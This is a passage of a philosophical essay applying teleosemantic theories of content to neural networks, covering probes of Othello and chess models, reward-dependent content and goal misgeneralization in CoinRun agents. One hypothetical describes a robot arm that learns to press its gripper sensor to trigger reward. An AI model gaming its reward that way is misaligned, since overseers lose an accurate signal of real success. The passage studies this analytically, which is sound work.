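Schulte and Butlin show that a teleosemantic theory need not be liberal. They use an extra condition to settle which states are representations, and can still use function to settle what those states represent. But they need to explain why the extra condition matters. If we posit content because it explains success, a bacterium's escape seems to call for the same explanation as a toad's meal. Artiga's reply fits that reason for positing content better, but Schulte's is harder for Burge to reject. The objection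 therefore counts more against the claim that function is sufficient for representation than against the claim that function determines content.

### Hutto and Myin: directed but not true or false

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that function gives content even to a frog's signals. They accept that selection can produce states directed at things in the world, and that these states can fail to perform their function. They call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". But they hold that such states guide responses without representing anything as being the case. In their view, only creatures with certain social practices have contentful thoughts. They call the difficulty of explaining content in naturalistic terms the Hard Problem of Content.

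In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) find two requirements for content in Hutto and Myin's argument against teleosemantics. A contentful state must be true or false, and it must represent its object in a particular way, or under a particular description, which philosophers call intensionality (with an "s"). Hutto and Myin argue that teleosemantics provides neither property.

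Their objection about truth is that adding a function to a correlation does not produce content. Smoke correlates with fire, but even if smoke had the function of correlating with fire, it would not represent that there was a fire. Mann and Pain accept this for the sake of argument, but reply that Millikan's theory does not start from correlations. On her theory, the way producers and consumers have adapted to each other determines which condition each signal is *supposed* to correspond to, and that condition may or may not hold. A signal can be true by accident if the producer misfires when the condition holds. This reply does not defend Dretske's or Neander's theories, which do build on correlations or causal responses.

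Rescorla and Burge also deny that this kind of correspondence amounts to truth, but Mann and Pain complain that neither specifies what is missing. John Haugeland comes closer to specifying it. He imagines birds that have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies around them are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland argues that we cannot say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every healthy bird reacts this way and biology has no standard by which a whole species could be wrong. He holds that real representation requires a commitment to treating objects as stable and consistent.

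Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself depend on functions. Millikan could also answer more directly that, on her theory, the birds' signal represents poison, not yellow, because avoiding butterflies helped the birds' ancestors when the butterflies were poisonous. Every bird in the species is then wrong about the striped butterflies.

This disagreement may be partly verbal. Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan about how the frog's signal works and why it sometimes fails, and they too base the difference between success and failure on selected functions. If they require nothing more for truth, they differ from her only in refusing to use the word "true".

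Mann and Pain also require content to be intensional. They illustrate this with a man called Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later he hears that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and is upset. He does not know that Clemens and Twain are the same man. Both of his beliefs are true in the same circumstances, so a theory that gives only truth conditions seems unable to explain his change of mood. The traditional solution is that the two beliefs present the man in different ways, and that this difference is part of their content.

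Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to include ways of presenting things. Fred, whose neighbour is Twain, may have two mental vehicles for the same man, of the kind Millikan calls "unicepts". The name "Twain" activates one and his neighbour's face activates the other. Only the second is connected to Fred's memories of his neighbour, so only the belief that uses it upsets him. The two beliefs have the same content but different effects.

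This reply works for Fred but not for everything Hutto and Myin say about intensionality. They also draw on Fodor's argument that selection cannot favour one description of a frog's target over another. "Fly" and "small dark moving thing" are not two ways of presenting the same content, because a pellet makes one true and the other false, so giving the frog two vehicles would not help decide between them. Mann and Pain therefore have a good answer to the claim that selected states cannot be true or false, but Millikan still has to defend her answer to the indeterminacy problem.

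### Rosenberg: no determinate content anywhere

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg thinks that nobody can solve that problem, and draws a much more radical conclusion. His argument is roughly this:

1. If brain states have content, a naturalistic process must give it to them, and selection (including selection through learning) is the best candidate.
2. Selection does not give them determinate content, as the frog shows.
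3. Human brains are products of the same kinds of process.
4. So no human thought has determinate content either.

Fodor treated the indeterminacy as a reason to reject teleosemantics. Rosenberg keeps teleosemantics as the best theory available and rejects determinate content instead. He holds that introspection gives us the illusion that our thoughts are about particular things.

Critics often object that Rosenberg's view undermines itself, because if it is true, nobody can believe or assert it. Rosenberg can answer that the objection assumes that believing and asserting require content, which he denies. He would then need another account of what he is doing when he argues for his view, but needing one does not show which of his premises is false.

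Neander and Millikan reject the second premise, as each assigns the frog's signal a single content. Bergman accepts indeterminacy in the frog but rejects the step from frogs to people, because people use their beliefs in inferences that narrow down what those beliefs are about. Someone who believes there is a fly on the table may infer that it has six legs, but someone who believes only that there is a small dark moving thing there will not.

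Rosenberg could respond that an inference is just one brain state causing another, so connecting the states may not help if each is indeterminate. We might reinterpret all of a person's thoughts together so that every inference still made sense. Egan's list of candidates for the frog's signal includes "undetached fly part", which would be hard to exclude by appeal to inferences. But there is an undetached fly part on the table exactly when there is a fly on the table, so a belief about what is on the table is true in the same situations under either interpretation. This kind of indeterminacy therefore does not make it harder to say when someone is mistaken.

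Rosenberg's argument is more serious where the interpretations disagree about truth, as "fly" and "food" do. People use one concept in many inferences and actions, and an interpretation has to fit all of them, which excludes far more candidates than a frog's single response does. Teleosemanticists lack a full account of concepts, so they have not shown that this requirement always leaves only one interpretation. But Rosenberg needs to show that it never leaves only one, and the frog provides little evidence for that. Even if content were indeterminate, some errors would still be possible, such as a frog's signal when nothing is there.

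### Wu: does the theory presuppose representation?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects that teleosemantics and several rival theories can explain why a representation has its content, but not how a physical system first came to have representations. Wu thinks large language models make this question urgent because it is unclear whether they have representations at all.

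Wu asks about states that are about something, that the system uses in ways sensitive to what they are about, and that can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation.

Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but objects to the way teleosemantic theories appeal to a system's use of its states. On these theories, a state has content only if it belongs to a system that uses it to guide behaviour in the right way. Wu argues that such a system already uses its states as representations, so it cannot explain where the first representation came from. If we explain the system's organisation by an earlier organisation, the same question arises about the earlier one. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

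The best reply is to describe the use of a state without mentioning content. Mann and Pain say that they do not build any meaning into the word "signal" at the outset, and a simple history shows how this could work:

1. A bacterium contains a chemical, X, whose level rises when a certain toxin is nearby. X has no effect on how the bacterium swims.
2. A mutation makes high levels of X cause the bacterium to turn.
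3. Turning tends to take it away from the toxin, so bacteria with the mutation leave more descendants.
4. The mutation spreads for this reason, and selection also favours bacteria in which X follows the toxin more closely.

By the end, one mechanism's function is to produce X when the toxin is present, and another's is to turn the bacterium away. On Millikan's theory, high levels of X now represent the toxin. Nothing in the first three steps has content, and the bacterium "uses" X only in the sense that X affects how it swims. Lewis's signalling games model the same transition more generally. They assume that senders can respond to states and receivers to signals, but the signals start out meaningless.

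Wu anticipates a reply of this kind and answers that a physical history does not explain why a state counts as a representation. But teleosemantics offers an explanation of this. It proposes that to be a representation is to have a certain kind of history and use, so describing how that history came about also describes how representation began. The proposal is not circular, though critics can reject it on other grounds, for example that it counts too many states as representations.

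Wu might reply that X does not meet the three conditions, since nothing in the bacterium registers a needless turn as a failure. That seems right, but a frog can also snap at a pellet without registering any error, and Millikan still counts its signal as false. If representation requires a system to recognise its own failures, the history above is incomplete, and a teleosemanticist would have to extend it to the evolution of learning or some other way to detect mistakes. Wu has not shown that those later steps would have to presuppose content when the earlier ones do not.

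## What training selects network features to represent

On a teleosemantic theory, whether a large language model has any representations depends largely on how engineers trained it.

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a new number, its activation, to the next layer. A large language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each "token", which may be part of a word). During training, a program calculates a *loss*, a number that is high when the output is far from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the program instead scores the output with a *reward* and adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. A *feature* is a direction or pattern of activation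 that researchers treat as a unit of representation, such as a pattern that occurs whenever the text is about dogs.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Natural selection acts on variants that exist side by side, but the usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts a single network. At each step, it works out how the loss L would change if each weight w were slightly larger, and moves the weight in whichever direction reduces the loss:

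change in w = −η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The method involves no rival networks and no copying. It compares the current weights only with nearby settings the network does not have.

The traditional account requires lineages of copies, so features get no selected functions directly. Shea's account accommodates features more easily, because feedback can stabilise an outcome without copying. Garson's account requires parts that outlast rivals for a common resource, which features inside a network arguably do.

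To see how, suppose that an input x produces a feature h = vx, which contributes wh to the output. Let t be the right output, e = t − wh the error, and the loss half the square of e. Gradient descent then makes these changes:

- change in w = η × e × h
- change in v = η × e × w × x

The weight w controls how later units use the feature, and it grows if the feature tends to be active when the output is too low. The weight v controls how the network produces the feature. Because the formula for updating v contains w, training does not improve the feature unless later units already use it. The producer and the consumer therefore adapt to each other, much as Millikan's theory requires. Features that contribute to the same output share one error, so once one feature has nearly eliminated it, others that carry the same information gain little more weight. The features compete to reduce the error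 roughly as nerve fibres compete for sites in the brain.

On its own, the rule for w resembles a standard model of classical conditioning, which is not a form of selection. But the rule for v changes a feature according to that feature's effect on the output. Features inside a network are therefore better candidates for having selected functions than direct links from input to output.

Engineers choose the loss but not the features, which they usually learn about only afterwards, if at all. Similarly, a breeder who selects fast horses may favour larger lungs without thinking about lungs. This is a reason to doubt that the features' functions come from the engineers' intentions, as a thermometer's function comes from its maker's.

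### From text to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the internal states of language models can be about anything beyond text, independently of how people interpret them. They answer that a state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing through causal links.
- A history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

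They do not claim that a model with such states has a mind or understands language.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first condition because people who perceive and act in the world wrote the training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as another link in this chain of communication.

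In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) questions this link because people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, past, future or fictional. The link could still hold if carrying information only requires changing a probability, since reports of rain are more common after rain even though novels mention rain too. But if the weather affects a report only through what the writer believes, the report carries at least as much information about the belief as about the weather. This brings back the problem of distal content, which teleosemantics has to solve by appealing to the history of selection.

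Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two ways in which training could do so. The main one is fine-tuning. Developers first *pre-train* a model to predict text, and then train it further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the loss

L = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where r is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since this stage began, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who choose only by factual accuracy. Training would then keep features that carry information about the facts because this information helped the model to give true answers.

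Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is fairly marginal. Pre-trained models are already impressive, so it would be odd if they had no content until they were fine-tuned. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters. Fine-tuning can add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a new standard of success. This is the right reply for anyone who bases content on history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that without a suitable history a network's states would have no content, however well organised they were.

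They propose their other route, text prediction alone, more tentatively. In some domains with strict rules, tracking whatever generates the sequence may be the best way to predict the next item. Their main evidence comes from networks that learned to predict moves in board games.

### Networks trained on board games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, using about 140,000 real games for one version and millions of computer-generated games for another. They gave it neither the rules nor a board. They then trained 64 *probes*, small separate networks that each predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether one square is black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025)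 reports that the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network and 1.7% of the time on the trained one.

A probe may detect something that the network does not use, just as a stethoscope detects a noise that does not help the heart to pump. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations to correspond to a different board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the network's performance stayed high when the researchers removed large parts of the tree of possible games from its training, so it was not simply recalling games.

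Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did badly at first. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes worked well when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. This way of classifying discs is a mild example of what Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a 2026 blog post, that the contents of network states may be partly "alien" to human concepts.

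Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this success the list of moves could explain by itself. Knowing which player placed each disc, without working out any flips, is enough to classify 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black, white and empty was only 74% accurate, so it is no evidence that the network works out flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99% accurate, compared with 81% from placement alone, which is good evidence that the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

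Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven language models. After training on all the generated games, each model made an illegal top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. The features of different models also matched closely, which suggests that training favours a similar structure each time. However, a match between two networks cannot show what either represents.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Othello networks by training them further on small invented tasks, each of which randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to every board position. A network that relied on positions should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for different positions. The networks instead tended to group sequences by which next moves were legal.

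This resembles the disagreement about the frog, since a feature might represent a disc or only the moves that the disc makes possible. The editing experiments are some evidence that it represents the disc, because changing the feature for one square altered the predicted moves as flipping the disc on that square would. But training to predict the next move rewards knowledge of the board only as far as it helps with that prediction, so it is unsurprising that the networks relied on legal moves in a new task.

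The results from chess are less favourable. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games and played them against opponents that used only legal moves to try to induce illegal replies. Every network could be induced to make an illegal move. The most effective opponent succeeded in at least 97% of games against each of the twelve networks trained on random games.

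Another opponent chose moves to maximise a probe's errors about the board. If the networks relied on the board state that the probe extracted, this strategy should have worked well, but against those twelve networks it worked less well than random moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the extracted board states play no causal role in predicting moves. However, their probes used only the last layer and classified pieces by colour, so other probes might find states that the networks do use.

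Prediction alone can therefore select for features that track a board, though it does not always do so. This result is harder to extend to ordinary text, because a list of Othello moves determines the position exactly, while ordinary text includes fiction and mistakes. The computer-generated games were also never played on a physical board, so for those games "the board" is a position that the rules define.

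### Word statistics and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that the selection history of language models poses a problem for the claim that they represent the world. It holds that a pre-trained model's features represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those features towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in ratings of answers.

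Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon say that it is. With the usual loss, a network does best on these texts by giving that answer a probability of 70%. The answer is false, but if it had been true and people had written the same texts, training would have had the same effect. Preference tuning is similar, because its loss depends on which answer the judges preferred, whether or not they were right.

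Garg's results on truth count against the claim about co-occurrence, at least in its simplest form. Probes trained to tell true from false statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were also 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier using only patterns in the wording did no better than chance on this test. The networks therefore seem to have a feature for something more general than wording. But informed people rarely disagree about such statements, so the feature could equally represent what they would accept as true.

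In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that language models depend on human raters for their connection with the world. A frog goes hungry when its detector misfires, whereas a language model is judged in training by how adequate its language is. Cojocariu adds that real grounding requires an organism's own experience of things, which text cannot supply.

The point about raters does not depend on that further claim, but it does not settle what the features represent. A dog that learns to find truffles for treats also depends on its owner's judgement, but we would still say that it detects truffles, because the owner digs them up before handing over the treat. What the features represent therefore depends on how closely the raters' judgements follow the facts.

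Some researchers appeal instead to structural correspondence. In several language models, for example, the similarities among activations for colour words partly match the similarities among the colours. Williams shares Godfrey-Smith's worry that such correspondences are too easy to find, and adds that a correspondence with one structure may be a side effect of a correspondence with another. If people use the words for similar colours in similar ways, a model could match the colours just by matching this usage.

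Similarly, Garg found that short sequences of letters in place names explain 61% of the variation in the places' locations worldwide. Published probes recovered most of the remaining variation, so the models contain information about location that can't easily be inferred from spelling. Within New York City, the probes showed no clear advantage over spelling.

Williams holds that a correspondence can give features content if the model exploits it to succeed at a task, and thinks some text-only models may do this. Williams follows Shea in holding that training determines what counts as success. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward. We therefore need to know what the reward measures to find out what the features represent.

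### What different rewards select for

Suppose three networks learn from different rewards, and each has a feature that training kept because of its effects. The table extends Neander's theory beyond the perceptual states it was meant for.

| Reward | What the feature does | Content on Shea's theory | Content on Neander's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters approve the answer | Makes the network call a mushroom edible | Raters believe that the mushroom is edible | Something in the description, or a trait of the mushroom that it reports |
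| The code passes its tests | Makes the network add a line to deal with empty lists | The list may be empty | A pattern in the existing code |
| A robot arm lifts a cup | Makes the arm reach to a certain place | The cup is in that place | An object of a certain shape is in that place |

**Raters' approval.** The raters' belief explains their approval directly, so Shea's theory favours that belief as the content. The mushroom's being edible explains the approval only if we add that raters usually know which mushrooms are edible. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the feature represents edibility, because the raters were supposed to reward accuracy. Both effects are real, since the feature led to accurate answers and those answers led to approval. The same kind of chain makes it hard to say what the frog's signal represents.

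The raters' mistakes can sometimes determine whether a feature represents edibility or the raters' beliefs about it. Suppose that raters are right about 950 mushrooms out of 1,000. If the 50 mistakes are random, the network cannot predict them, so it gains the most approval by tracking edibility. If all 50 are about one poisonous species that raters think is safe, the network gains more approval by calling that species edible. In that case, accurate answers about the species never won approval during training, so training cannot have given the feature the function of tracking whether that species is edible. A network's features may therefore represent the facts on subjects that raters know well and the raters' beliefs where they share a misconception.

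On Neander's theory, the feature cannot represent the rater's belief. The rating comes after the answer, so the belief it expresses does not cause the feature.

**Passed tests.** When a program runs the network's code and checks the result, nobody's opinion of the code affects the reward. If the tests include an empty list, the extra line helps because the list really can be empty, so on both Shea's and Millikan's theories the feature represents that the list can be empty. If no test includes an empty list, the line doesn't affect the reward, and training doesn't favour keeping the feature. If a test's expected result is wrong, training favours features that track that result. The test author's beliefs can therefore still matter, but only through mistakes or gaps in the tests. For a program that checks mathematical proofs, the difference between passing and being correct can be very small.

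**Physical success.** The arm succeeds only if the cup is where it reaches, so on both theories in the table the feature represents a condition of the world. As with the frog, the theories differ over whether it represents a cup or anything with the right shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's bodily states and its actions. They argue that training keeps some states in these models because those states help the robot bring about the right result. Their claim is clearest when training scores the result. If training instead scores how closely the arm copies a recorded demonstration, success depends on what the demonstrator did.

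Adding a camera or a body to a network does not by itself change what its features represent. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and that training had no evident tendency to select features for tracking anything that did not help with matching. Similarly, a language model does not gain new contents just because engineers connect it to a robot that carries out its commands.

It is better to treat reward as the success and each feature's content as the condition that made success possible. Every feature that training kept for its effects helped to increase reward. If all three features represented only that a reward is coming, every such feature would have the same content, which could not explain why they lead to different outputs. However, when engineers train a network specifically to predict rewards, its output does represent how much reward to expect.

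A feature's content could also include the reward signal when that signal no longer accompanies the result engineers wanted. Suppose a sensor in the gripper registers a lifted cup, and the arm learns to press the sensor against the table. Garson and Papineau's treatment of rats that stimulate their own brains suggests that the feature behind this movement correctly represents that pressing there will set off the sensor. If the feature's function instead depended on what engineers wanted, it would falsely represent a cup, but this account would rely on intentions, which teleosemanticists set out to explain.

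## When a network feature misrepresents

Whether the robot arm's feature is accurate depends on whether it represents a cup or a pressed sensor. Researchers face a similar question whenever a feature fires on an unexpected input. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier whose makers deliberately trained it on wolf pictures that all had snow in them. It then answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there was not. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that drives the answer "wolf", labels it "wolf", and then sees it fire on a husky in the snow. The feature may represent wolves and be wrong about this picture, or it may correctly represent snow and have the wrong label.

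The classifier's answer is false either way. If the feature represents snow, the mistake comes later, in the step from snow to "wolf". As with Joan and the fox, a researcher can always remove an apparent error by assigning a broader or different content, and so needs evidence about when doing so is justified.

### Four tests

To show that a feature misrepresents a condition, a researcher needs evidence that:

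1. The feature carries information about the condition.
2. Later parts of the network use that information.
3. Training kept the feature because of this use.
4. When the feature fires without the condition, the network proceeds as if the condition held.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed versions of all of these except the one about training, which teleosemantics adds.

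| Test | Measurement | What the measurement cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe to predict the condition from activations, and try it on new inputs | That the network uses the information |
| Use | Alter the feature and see how the output changes | Which of several correlated conditions the feature represents |
| History | Examine the training data and reward, or retrain with different data | Which of the feature's past effects fixes its content |
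| Error | Find a case where the feature fires without the condition, correct the feature, and see whether the output improves | That the researcher chose the right condition |

A mistaken state can carry as much information as an accurate one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. This person reaches to the wrong side, but their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. A probe may also succeed by chance. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and properties grows with network size.

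**Use.** Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a feature carries the information that the subject is singular to later layers, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably changed something else. This is a common problem because the same activations carry information about many properties. One popular method repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the information the probe used. Harding points out that this can also delete information about other properties, and that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the target information.

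Engineers can inspect a network's training data and retrain the network with one thing changed. Nobody can do this with a frog's evolutionary history. Retraining shows what the new data would produce, but we still need a theory of content to determine which part of the original history matters. Harding also thinks it is unclear whether what a language model picks up from its prompt counts as a suitable kind of learning. Harding avoids these questions by letting the researcher stipulate the task, so a feature represents something only relative to that task.

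### Correcting a feature

Harding illustrates the test for error with BERT, an early language model that engineers can train to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher would:

1. Train several probes to predict a word's part of speech from BERT's activations.
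2. Change the activations for this sentence so that every probe moves closer to the right answer, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before.
3. Run the rest of the network and see whether it is now more likely to accept the sentence.

If it is, the original activations misrepresented the word. In symbols, let h be the activations, a(h) the altered activations, g a probe and p the correct probabilities. Step 2 requires that

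D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. Here p gives "noun" a probability of 1, so D is just −log of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". The condition therefore says that every probe must now consider "noun" more likely.

No experiment can try every plausible probe or control for every other property. Changing an early layer also makes the results harder to interpret, because later layers may compensate, or the altered activations may be so unusual that the network behaves strangely.

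The test's result also depends on which output the researcher examines. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The network sometimes "hallucinated" a feature of the game that was not on the screen, which briefly made its estimates of future reward inaccurate but did not change its play. Correcting the hallucination would presumably have improved the estimates but not the moves, so Harding's test would find an error if the task is to predict reward but not if it is to play well. The test could also miss an error that cancels out another, since correcting only one of them would make the output worse.

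Other accounts drop the requirement that error be possible. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions for representation. The state must carry information, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who uses a map of Toronto with a reversed compass will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. A teleosemanticist can agree, since the map's content comes from how people have successfully used such maps. But Yetman's conditions do not determine when a feature is false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which concerns only beliefs, calls Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes. The paper already requires accuracy, and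 anything that can be scored for accuracy can presumably be inaccurate.

### Errors in an algorithm that almost fits

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) approach error by asking what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm's variables must correspond to parts or patterns of the network, and changing those parts or patterns must affect the output in the same way as changing the variables would in the algorithm. The algorithm is then a *causal abstraction* of the network, a causal model that leaves out some of the network's detail.

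Their main example is a task in which the input is two pairs of pictures, perhaps two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

- B₁ records whether the first pair matches.
- B₂ records whether the second pair matches.
- The output is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

Geiger and others had earlier found this algorithm in a trained network. Its variables appeared once the researchers rotated the space of activations, though they did not correspond to separate groups of units. Geiger and colleagues suggest that whatever plays the role of B₂ in such a network represents that the second pair matches.

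Suppose one mismatched pair of faces puts a network into the state that usually goes with a match, and the network gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it has misrepresented the faces as matching, but another algorithm fits the network better. This algorithm replaces B₂ with a variable that records "the second pair matches *or* is this particular pair". On that description the state is accurate, so the disjunction problem returns. Geiger and colleagues conclude that to count such cases as errors, we seem to have to prefer an algorithm that fits the network less well. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict more about new cases, or that a larger system may treat the odd response as a mistake and tend to correct it.

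Teleosemantics offers a different reason. If training penalised wrong answers, the state helped reduce the loss by occurring when the faces matched, never by occurring for the odd pair, so the odd pair does not help explain why training kept the state. This reason does not depend on which algorithm we find simpler, but it requires the state's training history, which the causal account leaves out.

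A causal abstraction is also weak evidence if researchers can map variables to activations in any way they like. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof that, with unrestricted mappings and under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Many researchers therefore allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues add that a good mapping should help predict what the network does with new inputs.

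### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this kind of ambiguity date from 2021 and 2022 and used small networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

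The agent sometimes reached the coin anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way, and it reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that simply kept moving or jumping to the right reached it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided hazards better. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

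The network has two outputs. The "actor" chooses moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor and the critic relied on slightly different substitutes for the coin.

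These experiments changed the levels, not the network's activations, so they did not isolate a feature. Suppose, though, that the critic's estimate depends on a feature that fires near the end wall. Someone who had seen only the training levels could reasonably label it "coin". A probe would support this label, because in those levels the feature fires exactly when the agent is near the coin. An intervention would also support it, because suppressing the feature would lower the estimate, as one would expect if the coin were gone. The label "right-hand end" would pass both tests equally well, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training.

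When the coin is moved elsewhere, the feature fires as the agent reaches the right-hand end, even though no coin is there. This is a misrepresentation if the feature means "coin", but accurate if it means "right-hand end".

**Informational theories.** On Neander's theory, extended to networks, a feature must represent something it responds to. This feature responds the same way when the coin is removed, so it represents the right-hand end of the level and is accurate. Dretske's theory gives a less definite answer, because the feature indicated both the coin and the end of the level with certainty during training, and it is hard to say which of these explains why training recruited it.

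**Consumer-based theories.** On Millikan's theory, the feature represents whatever made it useful for later parts of the network to respond as they did. Going to the end of the level brought reward only because the coin was there, so the feature represents the coin and is false when the coin is elsewhere. Shea's theory plausibly gives the same result, since the coin explains the reward more directly than the end of the level does.

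The coin was only at the right-hand end, so it was specific to the occasions when the feature fired, unlike a background condition such as the oxygen that beavers need. What counted as success is also clearer here than in the frog's case, because the reward program checked only whether the agent had reached the coin.

A better objection is that nothing in the agent's training could have taught it the difference between the coin and the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm compared rewarded scenes from training with unlabelled scenes from new levels, and produced both as hypotheses about what earned the reward. In one version of their method, a person then had to choose between them. Millikan can reply that a frog's experience need not teach it to distinguish food from pellets either, but this won't persuade anyone who finds that claim about the frog implausible.

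The other two accounts depend on the researcher's choices:

| Approach | What the feature represents | At a right-hand end with no coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Right-hand end | Correct |
| Millikan, Shea | Coin | False |
| Harding | Depends on the levels and task the researcher chooses | Unsettled |
| Geiger and colleagues | Right-hand end, if the aim is to predict behaviour in new levels | Correct |

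Several judgments do not depend on the theory. The critic's estimate is too high when there is no coin at the end, because no reward is coming. The feature does not *detect* coins, since it does not respond to them. If it fired in the middle of a level, with neither a coin nor an end wall nearby, it would misrepresent the scene under either label. The hallucinations in *Understanding RL Vision* seem to be errors of this clearer kind, if the researchers identified the features correctly.

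The disagreement also disappears if training separates the two conditions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to reach coins anywhere. A feature that guided such an agent by responding to coins would represent coins on both Neander's and Millikan's theories.

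### Labels that behaviour suggests

Behaviour alone can suggest the wrong label. In a related experiment, engineers trained an agent to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent often went to the corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) nevertheless identifies several internal channels that track where the cheese is. "Cheese" may be the right label for those channels, even though the agent's behaviour suggests that the network has no feature for cheese. The agent may go to the corner because other parts of the network outweigh those channels.

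Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape. Other agents seem to prefer the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this apparent preference to the colour channel an agent happens to use to detect its goal. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that relied on the red channel could go to a red line without responding to its shape. Both "line" and "yellow" would then be wrong labels for the feature behind its choice.

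Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, can mislead in the same way. In the game Breakout, a player can score well by knocking a tunnel through a wall of bricks. A saliency map for an agent playing the game highlighted the tunnel, as if the agent had learned to aim there. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) reports that when the experimenters moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not follow. The tunnel therefore had not caused the highlighting.

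### Probes for truth

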